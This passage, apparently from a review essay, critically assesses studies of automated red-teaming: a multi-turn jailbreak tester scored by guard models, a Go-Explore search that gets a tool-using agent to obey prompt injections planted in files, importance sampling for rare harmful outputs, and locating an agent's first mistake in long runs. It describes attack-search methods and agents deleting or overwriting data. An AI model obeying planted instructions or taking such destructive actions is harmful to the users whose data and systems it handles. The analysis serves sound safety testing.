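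The judge could also have favoured the new method, because a guard model decided success in the tests and the two-level tester had trained on a guard model's ratings. Belaire and colleagues don't report having people check the verdicts. When they trained the tester with a different company's guard model, ShieldGemma, its success rate fell from 75.2 to 62.2 per cent. They attribute this to ShieldGemma being a weaker judge. But training with a one-billion-parameter version of LlamaGuard worked as well as training with the eight-billion-parameter version, so the drop might instead reflect a mismatch between the training judge and the test judge. Some figures are uncertain, since MTSA scores 77 per cent in one table and 87 per cent in another for what appears to be the same test.

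The results provide little evidence about long searches. Successful conversations took 4.1 turns on average even with a limit of 30, so few can have come close to the limit. The first success was also not hard to find, since the untrained tester succeeded about once in 48 requests and received a graded score after every turn. A tester looking for a failure that occurs once in a million conversations, with only a yes-or-no result at the end, would have neither advantage.

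A graded score can also be misleading here. The objective adds up harm over the conversation, so if the tester's own messages look harmless, a conversation with ten replies rated 0.3 each scores higher than one with a single reply rated 0.9, even though the first may contain no failure.

### Go-Explore against a tool-using agent

Researchers have also used archives of saved states to test language models. *Large Empirical Case Study* (Bhatt, Wood and colleagues, January 2026) applied Go-Explore to an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024. The agent could read and write files, run commands, send email and use the web. The experiments tested whether it would obey instructions planted in some of the files, a weakness known as prompt injection. Go-Explore varied the user's messages, returned to saved states and continued from there, to a depth of at most six. The main experiments consisted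 of 28 runs of 20 to 180 seconds each.

Bhatt and colleagues distinguish a finding, which is any run that sets off an automatic detector, from a verified attack, which must also show a causal chain: the agent reads a planted instruction, immediately carries out a dangerous operation, and the operation succeeds. They estimate that 70 to 90 per cent of findings are false positives. The definition of a verified attack excludes cases where the agent reads an instruction early and acts on it several steps later.

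The experiment compared two definitions of a cell. One used only the names of the tools the agent had called. The other added the tools' inputs and outputs and the latest user messages, so that two different requests would fall into different cells even if the agent refused both. Each definition was tested in five 90-second runs with different random seeds.

| Random seed | Findings, tool names only | Findings, full description |
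|---|---|---|
| 42 | 2 | 16 |
| 123 | 0 | 0 |
| 456 | 1 | 1 |
| 789 | 3 | 4 |
| 1337 | 3 | 2 |
| Average and spread | 1.8 ± 1.3 | 4.6 ± 6.0 |

The whole difference between the averages comes from seed 42. Without it, both definitions average 1.75 findings. Bhatt and colleagues rightly conclude that a comparison based on one seed is unreliable, but the eightfold variation they report between seeds is actually the ratio between the two definitions on seed 42.

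Results also vary between runs with the same seed. In another experiment, three 60-second runs of the same simple agent, all with seed 42, produced 7, 0 and 0 findings. GPT-4o-mini sampled its replies at random, and the solver couldn't control that randomness. Some of the apparent effect of the seed is therefore probably ordinary variation between runs.

But nearly all the other experiments used only seed 42, including the one on reward bonuses. The bonuses gave extra points for new situations, for detector alarms and most of all for verified attacks. With fully described cells, adding them cut findings from 16 to 1 and tool calls from 84 to 7. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that such bonuses are consistently harmful.

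But the 16 findings were an outlier. Without bonuses, the other four seeds produced 0, 1, 4 and 2 findings, so a single finding is unremarkable with or without bonuses. With the simpler cells, adding bonuses raised the number of findings from 2 to 18. None of these four runs produced a verified attack. The experiment can't show whether bonuses help or hurt, and the next step would be to repeat each condition with several seeds.

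The evidence for simple cells has a similar weakness. Bhatt and colleagues attribute six verified attacks to cells based on tool names and none to more detailed cells. All six come from one run on seed 42, which lasted 150 seconds, used a filter against suspicious prompts, and made 411 tool calls. The runs that compared cell definitions lasted 90 seconds, had no filter, and made about 80 to 90 calls. In another test on seed 42, a simple agent searched for 180 seconds and found nothing.

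The results table lists 17 verified attacks, although the text counts 13, and every one came from a run with seed 42. The study didn't test random messages without an archive, so it doesn't show how much returning to stored states helped. It also concerns short runs, since 90 per cent of the attack chains with a recorded depth were three or four steps deep.

A separate set of runs, without the filter, used up to 100 independent searches. Adding searches kept turning up more attacks, 54 in total, but the number of different types stopped at four after about 20 searches. Most of the later attacks were repeats, so the number of attacks is a poor measure of how much of the system a search has covered.

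### Estimating how often a model fails by chance

In September 2026, Yang, Mittal and colleagues published a method for studying a different source of failure, the model's own random sampling. They keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often this sampling leads to a harmful output. The disturbances are the sampled tokens, and the horizon is the length of the output. This setting has a major advantage over the crosswalk example because the model provides the exact probability of every disturbance.

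Their sampler is a copy of the model with slightly altered weights. Training changes the copy so that the event becomes common, and importance weights then correct for the change. To make the event more common without making the weights too uneven, Yang and colleagues maximise the average of

$$S - \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \text{KL}(q_\ell \,\|\, p_\ell),$$

where $p_\ell$ and $q_\ell$ are the original and altered models' distributions for token $\ell$, and $L$ is the number of tokens. $S$ is a graded score that rises as the event becomes more likely. The second term is the same kind of penalty that Güzel and colleagues used to keep their agent close to human behaviour. Training raises $\lambda$ when the weights become too uneven and lowers it when they are even enough.

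They tested the method on GPT-2, with about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2, with about 2.6 billion. The 319 events had probabilities as low as one in a billion, and no output was longer than 50 tokens. In most cases, the event was a particular token appearing, and $S$ was the average log-probability of that token. The model's probability for the token is known at each step even when the token doesn't appear, so ordinary samples give an accurate reference value for checking the answers.

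For 60 GPT-2 events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in ten million, 95 per cent of the estimates were typically within a factor of about 15 of the true value when each estimate used 128 samples. The next table shows how many samples each GPT-2 estimate needed for 95 per cent of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true value. The first two rows are averages over ten events, and the last column compares total computing time, including training.

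| Event | Probability | Ordinary samples | Weighted samples | Saving in computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, output of 10 tokens | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87 million | 349 | 1,750 times |
| One token, output of 50 tokens | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times |
| Three tokens in order, 10 tokens | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| Three tokens in any order, 10 tokens | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
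| Three common tokens in order, 10 tokens | 0.0026 | 1,156 | 96 | none (59 times slower) |

The method is worth using only for rare events, because training in the single-token tests took 38,400 outputs before the first estimate. It also needed more weighted samples on the larger model, Gemma-2, than on GPT-2 (1,445 compared with 349) for single tokens of similar rarity in ten-token outputs. Other methods did much worse. One, a sampler that repeatedly edits whole texts guided by a score, recorded no events once their probability fell below about one in 100,000.

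The score $S$ is a heuristic reward, and real failures will rarely have one as good as the log-probability of a single token. Yang and colleagues suggest scoring a necessary condition, such as issuing a delete command when the failure is a destructive deletion by an agent with elevated permissions. A score that is too broad only wastes samples, since the final estimate counts only real events, but one that is too narrow is more dangerous. If an agent can also destroy data by overwriting it, a sampler trained towards delete commands may almost never produce the overwriting cases, and most estimates will be too low. As with the drone sampler that wrongly learned a value of zero, the error would be hard to detect because the samples would agree with one another.

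Length is the other obstacle. An agent that takes 200 steps and writes 100 tokens at each produces 20,000 tokens, compared with 50 in these tests. If each token multiplied the second moment of the importance weights by 1.001, and the factors were independent, the combined factor would be about 480 million. An altered model would have to match the original almost perfectly at nearly every token and change its behaviour only where it mattered. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, so outside testers can't use it on a model they reach only through a company's service.

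### Locating the first mistake in a long run

Real agents can already produce runs much longer than those the trained testers searched. Belaire and colleagues' tester had the longest horizon, at 30 turns, while Bhatt and colleagues' search stopped at a depth of six. Rahman, Kim and colleagues' study, also from September 2026, covers runs of up to 200 steps, with averages of 28 for software engineering, 33 for terminal work and 10 for data analysis in biology. The study addresses the problem of learning from a single result at the end of a run, but it doesn't show how to search runs of this length for failures, because nobody was trying to make the agents fail.

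Two annotators independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. A step counted as a mistake if it was wrong given the evidence available at the time and led away from any path that could still solve the task. The annotators' agreement was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where the first one was, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

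Rahman and colleagues then asked six judges to find the same step. The table gives the percentage of faulty runs in which each judge named the exact step and, in brackets, the percentage in which it came within three steps.

| Judge | Software engineering | Terminal work | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27 (46) | 30 (53) | 58 (82) |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 (49) | 32 (54) | 63 (79) |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19 (32) | 23 (40) | 53 (84) |
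| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18 (31) | 28 (47) | 37 (84) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12 (31) | 32 (54) | 50 (82) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 (17) | 25 (42) | 39 (76) |

The judges did best on the biology runs, which are the shortest, but only 38 of those runs were faulty. Rahman and colleagues say that longer runs are also harder to judge within each domain, but their preprint still has a placeholder for the supporting figure.

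They also trained Scout, a small judge with four billion parameters, and ran into sparse rewards. If Scout earned a reward only for labelling every step of a long run correctly, it would almost never earn one. If the reward averaged its accuracy on correct steps and on faulty steps, marking every step as correct would score 0.5 without catching any mistakes. They therefore multiplied the two accuracies, which gives that strategy zero, and added a smaller reward for the right verdict on the whole run.

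Using Scout to choose among several attempts by an agent raised the success rate from 81.8 to 90.2 per cent on a set of terminal tasks, and from 75.6 to 78.0 per cent on a set of software tasks. The selection used only Scout's rating of each whole run, so these results show that Scout can recognise good runs, but not that locating mistakes helps.

Rahman and colleagues argue that accurate step labels could give reinforcement learning a denser reward for training agents. A tester searching for failures could use the labels too. Suppose an agent reads a misleading tool output at step 5, makes its first mistake at step 6 and deletes a file at step 30. A tester with only a failure flag has to spread the credit over all 30 steps, whereas one with step labels can concentrate on the first six. Mistakes are common enough to provide feedback early in a search. After a correct step, the next step was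 wrong about 3 per cent of the time in software tasks and 5 per cent in terminal tasks. Runs with a mistake could also serve as an intermediate stage for multilevel splitting.

Such a reward would still be a heuristic. Software agents still solved the task in 72 per cent of the runs in which they made a mistake, so a tester rewarded for mistakes could collect many harmless ones. In terminal work, agents recovered in only 19 per cent of such runs, so a mistake would be a much better sign of failure. About 43 per cent of failed runs had no single turning point to label, and some of the most harmful actions occurred in runs that solved the task. Judges find the right step in fewer than a third of long runs, so a tester would also have many judging errors to exploit.
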